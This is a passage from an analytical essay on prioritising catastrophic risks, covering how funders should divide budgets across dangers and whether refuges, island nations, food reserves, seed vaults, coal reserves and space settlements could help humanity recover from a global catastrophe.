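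Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports much lower numbers from a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. The forecasts give a less than 5 per cent chance that AI will kill about a tenth of humanity by 2050, and an 8.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by then. On those figures, over 40 per cent of the danger comes from something other than AI, although most disasters on that scale would not be existential. Harford also worries that talk of AI distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and financial collapse, and says the most dangerous risks are the ones people stop watching because they are worrying about something else. If neglect makes a danger grow, the model understates the harm of concentrating on one risk, because it assumes the neglected danger stays constant.

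A more basic objection is that the numbers are too unreliable to rank anything. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay republished in 2026, these figures don't come from any validated method, and a government that acts on them owes the public an explanation that the forecasters can't supply. The top figure in a list of rough guesses is also likely to be too high, because a danger can rank first by being overestimated as well as by being large. These are good reasons for a planner to be less confident about which danger is largest, and so to split her effort more evenly. But she still has to rank the dangers, since any way of dividing a budget implies some view of what matters most.

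### Small donors

In *Giving your all*, the economist Steven Landsburg (1997) argued that people who want to help others should make all their donations to the single charity they think most worthy, even if it is only slightly better than the others. Suppose a donor decides that her first $100 should go to CARE, a charity that fights poverty, rather than to the American Cancer Society. Learning that a stranger had also given $100 to CARE wouldn't change her mind, because poverty would still be nearly as bad as before. Her own first $100 reduces poverty no more than the stranger's did, so her second $100 should go to CARE too.

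Suppose a donor divides a fixed sum between two charities, giving x dollars to the first and y to the second. Let a be the good done by one more dollar for the first charity, and b the same for the second. If her gifts are too small to change a or b, the good they do is roughly ax + by. This is largest when all the money goes to the charity with the higher value, even if the difference is small or she is unsure of both values and has to use her best estimates.

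Landsburg thought people split their gifts because they want to feel good about giving. Salmon replied in *On giving to charity* that the total a person gives is not fixed, and that someone who supports several causes may well give more than someone who has to choose one. That is a reasonable point about raising money, but it doesn't show that a given sum does more good if the donor divides it.

The argument depends on the donor being small. As Econlib (2008) put it when discussing Landsburg's idea, only a very rich and very generous donor could turn the world's most important cause into its second most important. Suppose the world has spent 6 units on one of two equal dangers and 4 on the other. A donor with a hundredth of a unit should give all of it to the neglected danger. A donor with 4 units should give 3 to the neglected danger and 1 to the other, bringing each to 7. Giving all 4 to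 the neglected danger would reverse the imbalance.

Landsburg's advice to individuals is therefore compatible with humanity as a whole spreading its spending across many risks. But his argument doesn't justify a government or a very large foundation funding only one thing, because spending on that scale changes which risk the next dollar should go toward.

### A large funder's reply

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, faced this problem across all of its giving. In *Worldview Diversification*, its co-founder Karnofsky (2016) defended putting substantial sums behind several "worldviews", or sets of debatable beliefs that each favour a certain kind of giving. One favours charities with proven results for the global poor, another favours helping farm animals, and a third favours reducing global catastrophic risks.

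He began with the case against his own policy. By his estimates, preventing malaria cost about $100 for each year of human life saved, while campaigns against cages could give a hen the equivalent of an extra year of life for about a cent. If a hen's year matters as much as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, but if hens don't matter at all, the campaigns do no good. The truth is unlikely to lie in the narrow range where the two are about equal. So one worldview is probably far better than the others, and a funder that wants the best average result should bet on its best guess. Investors diversify because they fear ruin, but a charity that backs the wrong cause suffers nothing comparable to bankruptcy.

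Karnofsky's first reply relies on diminishing returns. He guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare or the risks of advanced AI, spending ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, so that a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in each of the other nine. Putting the whole budget into the best one doubles its 5 units to 10, while dividing the budget equally does 5 + 9 = 14.

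The equal split isn't the best plan either. If returns follow the same pattern at every scale, the funder should give just over half of its money to the best worldview and divide the rest equally among the other nine, which would do nearly 16 units of good. But if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others, giving it everything is better than an equal split. Karnofsky conceded that a worldview that was better by orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. People who put the far future first claim that kind of advantage for work on existential risk, even if their arguments have only a small chance of being right. Karnofsky answered that he doubted such calculations and thought of the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable, but that won't persuade anyone who trusts the calculations.

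His second argument treats worldviews as people with different values. They agree, before knowing which of them will be rich, that whoever becomes rich will spend some of the money on what the others care about. If returns diminish steeply, the rich one would lose about half of the good they could have done by their own values, while the others would gain far more by theirs. Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, proposed dividing money into "buckets" for different worldviews. The size of each bucket would depend on how plausible the worldview was, how much was at stake if it was true, and fairness agreements of this kind.

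The funder now puts more weight on this second argument. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* says the most compelling reason to diversify is that worldviews can't be compared on a common scale, and accepts that diversifying will therefore fail to do the most good by any single standard. It also says that small donors may reasonably focus on one area. A critic could object that nobody ever made the imagined agreement. The method also needs a way to count worldviews, because a funder that splits one worldview into two similar ones may end up giving it a larger share of funding.

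A further difficulty is that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI all fall under the same worldview. Anyone who works on them wants to avoid catastrophe, so the risks can be compared on a common scale, and the argument from incomparable values gives no reason to fund work on all three. Diminishing returns are still a reason to spread funding, as is Karnofsky's practical point that a funder with staff in several fields can expand quickly in any of them if its views change.

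### When averting everything costs too much

The argument so far has assumed a fixed budget, but a society can raise its budget by giving up other things. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that even then it can be a mistake to avert every catastrophe for which the benefit exceeds the cost. They take their theme from the *Odyssey*, in which Circe tells Odysseus that he can't avoid both the monster Scylla and the whirlpool Charybdis, and should risk Scylla to escape the greater loss.

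Their simplest example has two dates. Consumption, meaning everything people use and enjoy, is 1 today. At the later date, two catastrophes will each halve consumption unless society averts them. Welfare at each date is −1/C, where C is consumption, and society adds the two figures together. Both are negative, so a total closer to zero is better. Under this formula, a given loss of consumption reduces welfare more when people are already poorer. Averting either catastrophe costs 35 per cent of consumption at both dates.

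| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Averting both catastrophes is better than averting neither, but averting exactly one is best. This is surprising because the benefit of averting either one alone exceeds the cost. Martin and Pindyck measure that benefit by society's willingness to pay, meaning the largest share of consumption it would give up at both dates to avert the catastrophe. Society would give up as much as 40 per cent to avert either one if the other were still to come, and doing so costs only 35 per cent. But it would give up only 60 per cent to avert both. After giving up 40 per cent for the first, it would give up at most another 20 for the second, which is a third of the 60 per cent it has left and too little to cover the 35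 per cent cost.

The example also shows that the presence of other dangers can strengthen the case for averting one. If only one catastrophe were coming, society would pay at most 33 per cent to avert it, so it would not act if the cost were 35 per cent. A second catastrophe would leave people poorer at the later date, which makes further losses hurt more and raises the value of averting the first to 40 per cent. A government that studies each danger as if the others didn't exist may therefore do too little about any one of them and also plan to avert too many in total.

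In the full model, consumption grows steadily, and several kinds of catastrophe strike independently and repeatedly, each cutting consumption permanently by some random fraction. Society can eliminate any kind by paying a permanent tax τ on consumption. Its willingness to pay to eliminate that kind alone is w. Martin and Pindyck use a number η for risk aversion, and a higher η means that losses hurt more when people are poor. (The formula −1/C corresponds to η = 2.) They then convert benefits and costs into units of welfare:

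- B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1
- K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

The best set of catastrophes to avert maximizes (1 + the sum of the Bs) divided by the product of the (1 + K)s. In their phrase, "benefits add, costs multiply". Benefits add because eliminating each kind of catastrophe removes a separate part of the expected loss. Costs multiply because each tax takes a share of what the earlier taxes have left, and people feel each further loss more as they have less.

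Suppose society has decided to avert catastrophe 1, which gives a score of (1 + B₁)/(1 + K₁). Adding catastrophe 2 multiplies the top of this fraction by 1 + B₂/(1 + B₁) and the bottom by 1 + K₂, so the score rises only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁. If catastrophe 2 were the only one worth averting, B₂/K₂ would only need to exceed 1. The more society gains by averting the first, the harder it is to justify averting the second. In one of the paper's examples, with η = 3, society would pay 60 per cent of consumption to avert the first catastrophe and 20 per cent to avert the second, although averting the second costs only 10 per cent. B₂/K₂ is about 2.4 but would have to exceed 6.25, so society should let the second happen.

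Many small catastrophes can have the same effect as a few large ones. If averting each is worth 2 per cent of consumption and costs 1.5 per cent, society should avert only 17 of them when η is 2, and only 6 when η is 4, however many more there are.

Martin and Pindyck also reject the rule that society should deal with the largest danger first and then see what else it can afford. Suppose that η is 2, that averting catastrophe A is worth 50 per cent of consumption and costs a third, and that averting either B or C is worth 37.5 per cent and costs 20 per cent. If society could avert only one, it should choose A, which scores 1.33 against 1.28 for either of the others. Averting all three scores 1.37, but averting only B and C scores highest, at 1.41. Their result therefore supports being selective, but the catastrophe to leave out may be the one that looks most urgent.

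They also tried the method on seven real dangers, including a pandemic, climate change, nuclear terrorism and floods. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* explains that they treated a pandemic that killed 3.5 per cent of people as equivalent to a 17.5 per cent fall in consumption, and guessed that averting it would cost 2 per cent of the world's output. The best set of dangers to avert depended on the assumptions about risk aversion and patience.

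The result holds only under certain conditions. Other dangers raise the value of averting each one only if η is greater than 1, though Martin and Pindyck note that economists usually put it between 2 and 5. The costs also have to be large, either individually or in total. If society is considering a few projects that each cost a tiny fraction of its income, it should carry out every one that is worth its cost, and most proposed measures against existential risk cost that little.

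The result also no longer holds if both the benefits and the costs of averting a catastrophe change the growth rate of consumption rather than its level. Society can then decide separately whether to avert each catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck think it less realistic to model costs this way. That seems right for a vaccine stockpile paid for by a tax, but it is less clear for a ban on a dangerous technology, because the main cost of the ban might well be slower growth.

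The most important limit here is that their catastrophes make people poorer but don't end humanity. The formula −1/C has no finite value when consumption is zero, so it can't be used to calculate how much to pay to avoid extinction. The survival model does cover extinction, and in it the dangers interact the other way. With two independent risks of 20 per cent, removing one raises the chance of survival by 16 points, from 64 to 80 per cent. Removing the other then raises it by 20 points, to 100 per cent. Removing one danger makes it more worthwhile to remove the next, because something else is less likely to kill the people saved.

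A danger nobody can reduce therefore also lowers the value of work on all the others. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues for much the same reason that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. In one version of his model, described on the Practical Ethics blog, the value of each century rises by a fixed amount, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r, where v is the value of this century and r is the risk in every century. If r is ten times higher, the same proportional cut is worth a tenth as much, because the civilisation it saves will probably not last long. The effect is much weaker if the danger is high now but will soon fall. A civilisation in that position has most to gain from reducing its largest danger, and if it can't do so, it should expect less from everything else it does.

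## Refuges and reserves on Earth

Any attempt to prevent a catastrophe may fail, so some researchers think humanity should put part of its effort into preparing for failure. On Earth, they propose refuges to keep people alive and reserves to store food, seeds or fuel for survivors. Both strengthen resilience, the last of the three layers of defence described earlier.

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, describes a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will occur, that the people in the refuge will survive it, and that they will then help civilisation recover when it could not have recovered without them. Suppose that the chance of a global catastrophe this century is 10 per cent, that the refuge would survive half of such catastrophes, and that its survivors would make the difference in one out of 20 of those cases. The refuge then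 lowers existential risk by 0.25 percentage points, leaving aside whether having it makes people less careful. If its survivors would make the difference in half of those cases, it lowers the risk by 2.5 points. Most of the dispute about refuges is over how often the survivors would make the difference.

### What a refuge has to do

A refuge can protect people only if they are already inside when disaster strikes or can get there in time. Beckstead doubts that American officials could reach their bunkers after learning that nuclear missiles were on the way. If a disease spreads before anyone feels ill, people who flee to a refuge may bring the infection with them. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) therefore recommends that people live in the refuge all the time, so it must be pleasant enough to attract residents.

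A refuge has to stay isolated, both from the hazard and from desperate people outside who might loot it. Baum and his co-authors think the ideal is "surface-independence", or complete isolation from the Earth's surface, which a refuge could achieve underground, underwater or in space. Such isolation creates engineering problems. For example, an underground refuge would overheat unless pipes carried its waste heat into the surrounding rock, groundwater or ice.

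The refuge also has to outlast the hazard. According to Beckstead, Switzerland's communal shelters hold food for four and a half months, while one American company planned to stock its shelters for a year and another advertised protection for six months to five years. A few months underground would get people through the worst of the fallout from ordinary nuclear weapons, but not from a cobalt bomb, a hypothetical weapon designed to spread radioactive cobalt-60 around the world. Cobalt-60 loses half its radioactivity every 5.26 years, so about 7 per cent would remain after 20 years. No such bomb is known to exist, and Beckstead doubts that one could spread its fallout evenly enough to kill everyone. If a hazard lasted for years, a refuge would have to grow food or synthesize it chemically. Baum and colleagues say that synthesis uses less energy but that the food may be less pleasant to eat.

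Finally, the survivors have to rebuild, which requires enough people of both sexes, useful skills, and supplies suited to the world they find outside. Governments did not design most existing bunkers for this. Mount Weather, one of the main American Cold War bunkers, was originally all-male.

### How few people could start again

Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, assumes that humanity would need 100 survivors living close to one another. He bases this on genetic studies suggesting that groups of about seventy people settled Polynesia and the Americas. If the survivors were scattered and unable to travel, humanity might need many thousands of them. He thinks that once the survivors were farming and multiplying as fast as early farmers, whose numbers doubled every thousand years, they would regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years.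 At that rate, 100 people would become about 100 million in 20,000 years.

Whether a refuge could matter depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they become deadlier. Hanson notes that for wars, earthquakes and some other disasters, the chance of an event more severe than s is roughly ks^(−α), where k and α are constants. For war deaths α is 0.41, so a war twice as deadly is only about 25 per cent less frequent. This pattern comes from events that left most people alive, so he has to guess how it continues as deaths approach the whole population.

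If everyone is equally vulnerable, a disaster kills as many people as the pattern predicts, up to the world's entire population. Hanson's model then gives a chance of about 1 in 1,000 each year that everyone dies. It gives almost no chance that only a few hundred people survive, so there would be little point in a refuge.

If people vary greatly in how well they can resist a disaster, Hanson suggests that the number of deaths, D, might follow 1/D = 1/S + 1/T instead. A disaster just strong enough to kill everyone in the first case (S = T) would now kill only half, and one ten times as strong would leave about 9 per cent alive. The chance of everyone dying falls below 1 in 3 million a year, and the chance of fewer than 100 people surviving is 1 in 500,000. In this version, preparations that halve the number of survivors humanity needs, or double the number who live through the collapse that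 follows, reduce the risk by about a quarter.

These gains are small in absolute terms. A quarter of 1 in 500,000 is 1 in 2 million a year, or 1 in 20,000 over a century, so they matter mainly to someone who puts great weight on future generations. Hanson also overstates the gain from cutting the number of survivors needed from 1,000 to 10, which he suggests might be done by storing sperm. By his own figure of 25 per cent for each halving, this would be equivalent to making disasters about seven times rarer, not the fifty times he says.

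The model also does not fit some disasters. Beckstead points out that rock breaks before an earthquake can get much stronger than magnitude 9.6, so no earthquake could threaten the whole world. Hanson calls his analysis crude, and it is mainly useful for showing that a refuge is worth building only against disasters that some people are much better placed to survive than others.

He would stock a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers and the tools they use, because 100 people could not run an industrial society and its machines would soon break down. They could take turns living in the refuge and practising their skills outside. Such a refuge might prevent extinction, but not necessarily a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Beckstead cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argues that industrial civilisation depended on a particular culture of science and industry,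 and might never have arisen if it had not arisen in Europe. If that is right, a refuge also needs people who can pass on that culture, and even they might not succeed.

### Disasters that are too small or too large

Beckstead's main objection to refuges is that most catastrophes would either leave many people alive outside them or kill the people inside. A 1979 American government report estimated that even an all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill between 35 and 77 per cent of Americans and 20 to 40 per cent of Russians within 30 days. By contrast, a hostile superintelligence could find and destroy any refuge, and self-replicating machines that consumed the living world would leave the occupants nothing to return to.

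The table compares how far different backups would help against technological dangers.

| Danger | Bunker or submarine | Remote island nation | Stored or emergency food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Protects against fallout, but supplies may run out before the climate recovers | Less likely to be a target, and a few could still feed themselves | Helps with the famine that might follow |
| Engineered pandemic | Works if people seal it before the infection arrives | Works if its borders close in time | Helps only if farming or transport breaks down |
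| Long global loss of electricity | Adds little | Loses imported fuel and spare parts | Helps while farms adapt |
| Hostile superintelligence or runaway self-replicating machines | No protection | No protection | No protection |

The last row matters most to someone who shares Ord's view that AI is the largest single danger. None of these backups would replace work on making AI safe.

Beckstead questions how much a refuge would add in the catastrophes in between. He thinks it extremely likely that more than one person in 10,000, or over 800,000 people today, would survive a collapse of industrial society. The survivors would include farmers and hunters, and would be left with far more food, housing and equipment than any refuge could store. More than 100 peoples also live with very little outside contact. They know how to live without modern technology, and most catastrophes would be unlikely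 to reach them.

Beckstead allows that a refuge might still help by keeping food, skills and people together while survivors elsewhere were scattered and struggling to cooperate. It might also keep its food from being shared too widely. Suppose the world has enough food to keep everyone alive for one year, but crops will fail for five. If people share the food equally, everyone starves after a year, whereas the same stock could keep a fifth of them alive for all five years. A secret or well-defended refuge could hold on to enough for its own people, although an armed group that seized a grain store could do the same. He concludes that refuges would probably do less good than ordinary work on disease and nuclear weapons, or than tests of ways to expand food production quickly.

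Supporters reply that refuges would also protect against dangers nobody has thought of. Beckstead answers that refuges would help with so few known dangers that they are unlikely to help with unknown ones. This is only weak evidence, because an unforeseen danger may be unlike the known ones. Even so, possible protection against unknown dangers is a poor reason to choose a refuge over a food reserve, which might also help with them.

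A better reply is that Beckstead considers only one catastrophe at a time. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) notes that a nuclear war could darken the sky, destroy electricity grids and leave a weakened population exposed to a pandemic. Because survivors of one disaster might die in the next, such combinations make it more likely that only the best-protected people would be left. But they also make it less likely that any particular refuge would protect its occupants from every disaster.

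### Shelters against engineered pathogens

Beckstead finds a refuge most plausible as protection against an engineered pandemic. Someone who wanted to kill everybody would have to infect even the isolated peoples, perhaps by spraying the disease from aircraft or designing it to spread through animals. If some isolated peoples did survive, the people in a well-stocked refuge might still be the only ones able to rebuild an advanced society. Ord estimated the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. Shelters that cut this risk by a tenth would raise humanity's chance of survival by a third of a percentage point, three times as much as removing all the existential risk he attributed to nuclear war.

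For a shelter against disease, clean air matters more than thick walls. Its occupants would have to filter incoming air, keep the pressure slightly higher inside than outside so that any leak flowed outwards, and quarantine anyone who entered. They would also need a way to tell whether the disease was still present outside. If it could survive in animals or soil, they might have to wait indefinitely or develop a vaccine inside the shelter.

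Existing shelters meet some of these requirements, though most were built for other purposes. As of 2010, Radius Engineering, an American company, had built 1,100 private shelters, advertised as protection against biological and nuclear attack, and it estimated that 10,000 people had access to one. Vivos, the company that planned to stock a year's food, had finished a shelter in Indiana by the time Beckstead wrote. The company planned to store sperm and eggs to help repopulate the Earth, and had received about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places. But customers would go to these shelters only in an emergency, and an engineered disease might infect them before they knew about it. A 2007 article that Beckstead quotes reported no refuge anywhere that was remote, self-sufficient, permanently occupied and meant to protect humanity from a range of extinction events.

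Submarines come closer, because their crews are already isolated when a disease breaks out. American nuclear submarines carry more than 100 people and can stay underwater for over 90 days. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017) proposes using them, or adapted versions, as refuges, since they could supply energy, oxygen and fresh water for years, and perhaps food. This is still a proposal, and submarines now in service carry far too little food to last for years. Many crews have also had few women or none.

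Recent research has paid more attention to protecting whole countries. Jehn and colleagues list good healthcare, public trust, secure supply chains and enforceable borders among the things that make a society resilient to biological catastrophe, but they don't list sealed shelters. All four would also help in an ordinary epidemic, so a government can justify paying for them without believing that extinction is likely. They help less if a disease spreads everywhere before anyone notices it, which is when people living permanently behind filters would have the greatest advantage.

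### Island nations

An island nation already has people, farms, hospitals and a government, so it avoids many of the problems of a bunker. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) compared 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders, using published data on their location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland, and the others were well behind. A later ranking on 14 factors, reported by Newswise, had the same top three, followed by Japan and Cuba. Japan was well behind in the first ranking, so the order below the top three seems to depend heavily on which factors the researchers count.

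The Covid-19 pandemic provided a partial test of the idea. Jehn and colleagues report that islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere, even though islands generally scored worse on preparedness for epidemics. Places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, while other places had 166.5 excess deaths per 100,000. Better government or fewer visitors may explain some of this difference. Covid-19 also gave governments some warning and killed a small fraction of those it infected. Boyd and Wilson do not settle how quickly an island could close its borders once a threat appeared elsewhere, and against a worse disease that speed might matter more than any factor they ranked.

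Boyd and Wilson studied a different danger in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (2022). Smoke from burning cities, or gas and dust from a huge volcanic eruption or asteroid impact, could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. They reduced existing estimates of each country's food production according to a model of crops after a nuclear war. They counted a country as able to feed itself if it could still produce 2,200 kilocalories per person per day.

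In the most severe scenario, with 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere, food production falls by about 99 per cent in the United States and 97 per cent in China. Only five of the 38 island nations in the data stay above the threshold. The table gives the preprint's figures, some of which Boyd and Wilson revised slightly for publication.

| Country | Normal output (kilocalories per person per day) | Output in the severe scenario |
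|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 |

On these numbers, Australia could feed another 85 million people. But the scenario is close to the worst case, and researchers still disagree about whether a nuclear war would produce that much soot. In one analysis that Boyd and Wilson cite, a war between the United States and Russia produces about 30 million tonnes. With 27 million tonnes, American production falls by 59 per cent instead of 99.

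A country with enough calories might still be unable to keep feeding its people. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* concludes that New Zealand's frost-resistant crops, at current production levels, could not feed all its citizens after a nuclear war. This is compatible with the figure in the table because much of the country's surplus is milk. In the severe scenario, New Zealand's usual dairy exports could still supply 142 per cent of its people's calories, but only if farmers could run their equipment and lorries could collect the milk. The country imports all its refined fuel, has closed its only oil refinery, and moves almost all its food by road.

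In *The Precipice*, Ord wrote that it was hard to see why New Zealand would not survive a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions intact. Boyd and Wilson disagree. They think the loss of trade could cause one failure after another, as fuel ran out and machines wore out, until the country returned to something like eighteenth-century farming. They recommend that New Zealand and Australia prepare by protecting transport, energy and manufacturing, since food is not their main weakness. That seems the right priority, and these preparations would probably cost less than building a new refuge for the same number of people.

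Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents about nuclear war, eruptions, asteroid impacts, pandemics and the loss of electricity, and found no country that was resilient to them all. Australia came closest, though its alliance with the United States could make it a target. Isolation helps a country keep out disease but leaves it far from help if its grid fails. A large industrial base makes it easier to produce emergency food but usually depends on digital systems that a cyberattack could disable. This is a reason to prepare several countries with different weaknesses instead of looking for the best refuge. The prominence of Australia and New Zealand should carry less weight than the number of studies suggests, because a small group of people produced much of the research on them. The group includes Boyd, a co-author of the review.

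### Food without much sunlight

Stored food and emergency production could keep many more people alive than refuges could. Jehn and colleagues describe several foods that people could produce in a darkened world. Seaweed would still grow in parts of the Pacific, fungi can grow on wood, and factories can make edible protein by feeding natural gas to bacteria. Paper mills and breweries could switch to making food. Livestock are also a reserve, since people could eat both the animals and their feed grain.

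*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* finds that low-cost foods of this kind, made with current technology, could provide adequate diets without any life-threatening deficiency, even in the most extreme food crises. This assumes that production rises quickly enough and that food reaches the people who need it. The study therefore shows that mass starvation would be avoidable in principle, but not whether governments at war or without electricity would manage to avoid it.

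A society needs both stored food and emergency production. Stores only delay starvation if there is no new source of food, and factories that take a year to convert are too late for people with three months of food. If a country had six months of food, and emergency production rose steadily from nothing to its full needs over a year, the stock would just cover the total shortfall. If conversion took two years, the shortfall would be a year's food and the stock would run out after about seven months. Plans, trained staff and pilot factories can shorten the conversion, and may cost less than storing another six months of food for everyone.

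### Seeds and coal

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened in 2008 inside a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island, keeps spare copies of seeds from collections around the world. The first withdrawal came in 2015, because Syria's civil war had cut off an international agricultural research centre from its seed bank near Aleppo. The centre took back some of the copies it had deposited, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later returned new seeds to the vault.

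The vault is one of the few backups that people have built and used. But the withdrawal followed a regional disaster, after which scientists could still arrange shipping, land and laboratories. Survivors of a global collapse might not be able to reach the Arctic or even know the vault was there. Jehn and colleagues use it as an example of infrastructure that many countries rely on but could not easily reach if something went wrong. Smaller collections on several continents, near farmers who know how to grow the crops, would be more useful to survivors. No seed collection would help much while it was too dark or cold to grow anything.

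The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) for leaving easily accessible coal in the ground. Coal powered the first industrialisation, and people who had lost modern machinery could still dig it up near the surface. If today's societies burn it all, their successors may find it harder to industrialise again. Leaving it there would also limit climate change, so its value as a backup need not justify the policy alone.

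Hanson thinks used-up resources would probably matter little, because growth rates do not seem to depend much on them. That evidence is not very reassuring here, because a country without coal can now buy fuel from abroad, while a lone society recovering from collapse could not. Survivors might manage with charcoal, water power and plentiful scrap metal, but nobody knows whether a society could industrialise that way. A coal reserve would matter most if enough people survived to need industry again within a few centuries but had lost the equipment to reach deeper deposits. It needs no staff or maintenance, but it lasts only as long as successive governments refuse to mine it.

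## Settlements beyond Earth

All the backups described so far would be on Earth, and advocates of settling space want one somewhere else. If a city on another world could live without supplies from Earth, its people would survive a disaster that killed everyone here, and could carry on alone or return to repopulate Earth. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk made this the best-known form of the insurance argument. The astronomer Carl Sagan went further, writing in *Pale Blue Dot* that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring" (quoted in Thorstad).

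*Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (Gottlieb 2019) compares a colony on Mars to health insurance, which people have to buy before they are dying. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in ten years, it would probably be too late to start building a colony. Gottlieb was answering Ian Stoner, a philosopher who thinks people should never colonise Mars because doing so would damage an object of great scientific interest. Gottlieb imagines a newly discovered pyramid that contains the best hope of a cure for cancer. Trying to reach the cure would destroy the pyramid and have only a 30 per cent chance of success. He expects most people to think it worth trying, and thinks that saving the whole species is an even stronger reason. He chose 30 per cent as a conservative figure for a Mars colony's chance of success, but doesn't explain how he arrived at it.

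In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb (2023) sets out the reasoning. A catastrophe can end humanity only if it reaches every separate group of people. Settling space would create groups that a single catastrophe might not reach, making extinction much less likely. How much less likely depends on which catastrophes could cross the distance between groups.

The case for leaving the Earth is strongest over very long periods. Natural threats such as asteroids are a good reason to leave eventually, but not a reason to hurry. Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, cites a traditional estimate that an asteroid large enough to cause extinction has about a 1 in 100 million chance of hitting the Earth each year. At that rate, humanity has a 99.9999 per cent chance of avoiding such an impact over the next century, but only about a 1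 in 22,000 chance of avoiding one for the billion years that the Earth should stay habitable. People might learn to deflect asteroids, but Ćirković points out that they could not deflect a stray black hole or neutron star.

### What a second world would need

A settlement is a full backup only if it could survive indefinitely without supplies from Earth. In Hanson's analysis, 100 survivors on Earth could start again by hunting and simple farming. Nobody could do that on Mars, where people would suffocate without working machinery. The settlers would need enough industry to replace every part of every machine that kept them alive. Gottlieb cites an estimate that a colony would need about 5,000 people to last long term. A colony that made its own computer chips and medicines might need far more.

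Gottlieb thinks Mars is the best site in the solar system. Its day is just over 24 hours long, it has plenty of ice, and its thin atmosphere blocks some radiation and could be used to pressurize buildings. The Moon has almost no atmosphere, its day lasts about 28 Earth days, and its temperature swings by about 320°C between day and night. A city floating 30 miles above Venus would have comfortable pressure and nearly normal gravity, but the planet's resources lie on a surface too hot to reach easily. If Mars turned out to be a poor home, he thinks it could still be a stop on the way to a better one, with its ice supplying rocket fuel.

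Nobody knows whether people can reliably have children in Martian gravity, which is 38 per cent of the Earth's. Gottlieb suggests building rotating stations in orbit where pregnant women could live in normal gravity, but the colony's survival would then depend on another complicated machine. He cites estimates that making Mars habitable outdoors would take 1,000 to 100,000 years.

In 2019 Ćirković expected a self-sufficient colony to take decades. His 2023 chapter cites a study by Cannon and Britt, *Feeding one million people on Mars*, for an estimate that Mars could not feed a million settlers for at least a hundred years. Food is only one of the things they would need. He also mentions humanity's failure to seriously settle Antarctica as a reason to ask how much it should spend on the Moon and Mars. Antarctica has breathable air, normal gravity and abundant ice, but no town that could survive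 without deliveries.

A colony could be useful before it was fully independent. In the comments on Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils*, an EA Forum essay, one reader points out that a base's occupants would only have to outlast a nuclear winter or a pandemic and then return to Earth. This is much easier than full independence, but people in a well-stocked shelter on Earth could do the same and would not need a ship to return.

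### What SpaceX plans

In January 2025 Musk called the Moon a distraction and said that his rocket company, SpaceX, was going straight to Mars. Fox Business' *Musk says SpaceX shifting focus to 'self-growing city' on moon before Mars* reports that in February 2026 he put the Moon first. He said that securing the future of civilisation was the "overriding priority" and that the Moon was faster. The table shows the calendar years implied by his statements and by the landing date SpaceX has reportedly given investors.

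| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Landing on the Moon without a crew | March 2027 |
| Start of work on a city on Mars | About 2031 to 2033 |
| "Self-growing" city on the Moon | Possibly before 2036 |
| City on Mars | 2046 or later |

Rockets can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two, whereas they can leave for Mars only every 26 months and take six months to get there. Engineers working on the Moon can therefore correct mistakes much sooner. Going to the Moon before Mars also fits American policy. NDTV's *Moon Before Mars?* describes a presidential order of December 2025 that calls for Americans to return to the Moon by 2028 and for the first parts of a permanent outpost by 2030.

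In July 2026 Musk said he hoped to take up to tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years. He admitted the figure was rather outrageous when only about a dozen people had ever been to the Moon (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*). In August he told investors about plans for satellite factories on the Moon (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*). SpaceX had just announced a $542 million loss from its launch business in its first quarter as a public company.

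Musk's projects often run late, and in 2025 he was still aiming to send an uncrewed ship to Mars by the end of 2026. But even if he kept to his plans, humanity would be without a backup for a long time, because none of these dates is for a city that could survive without Earth. If work on Mars starts in the early 2030s and Cannon and Britt are right, the planet could not feed a million people until at least the 2130s, long after 2038, Ord's median date for AI capable of taking over the world.

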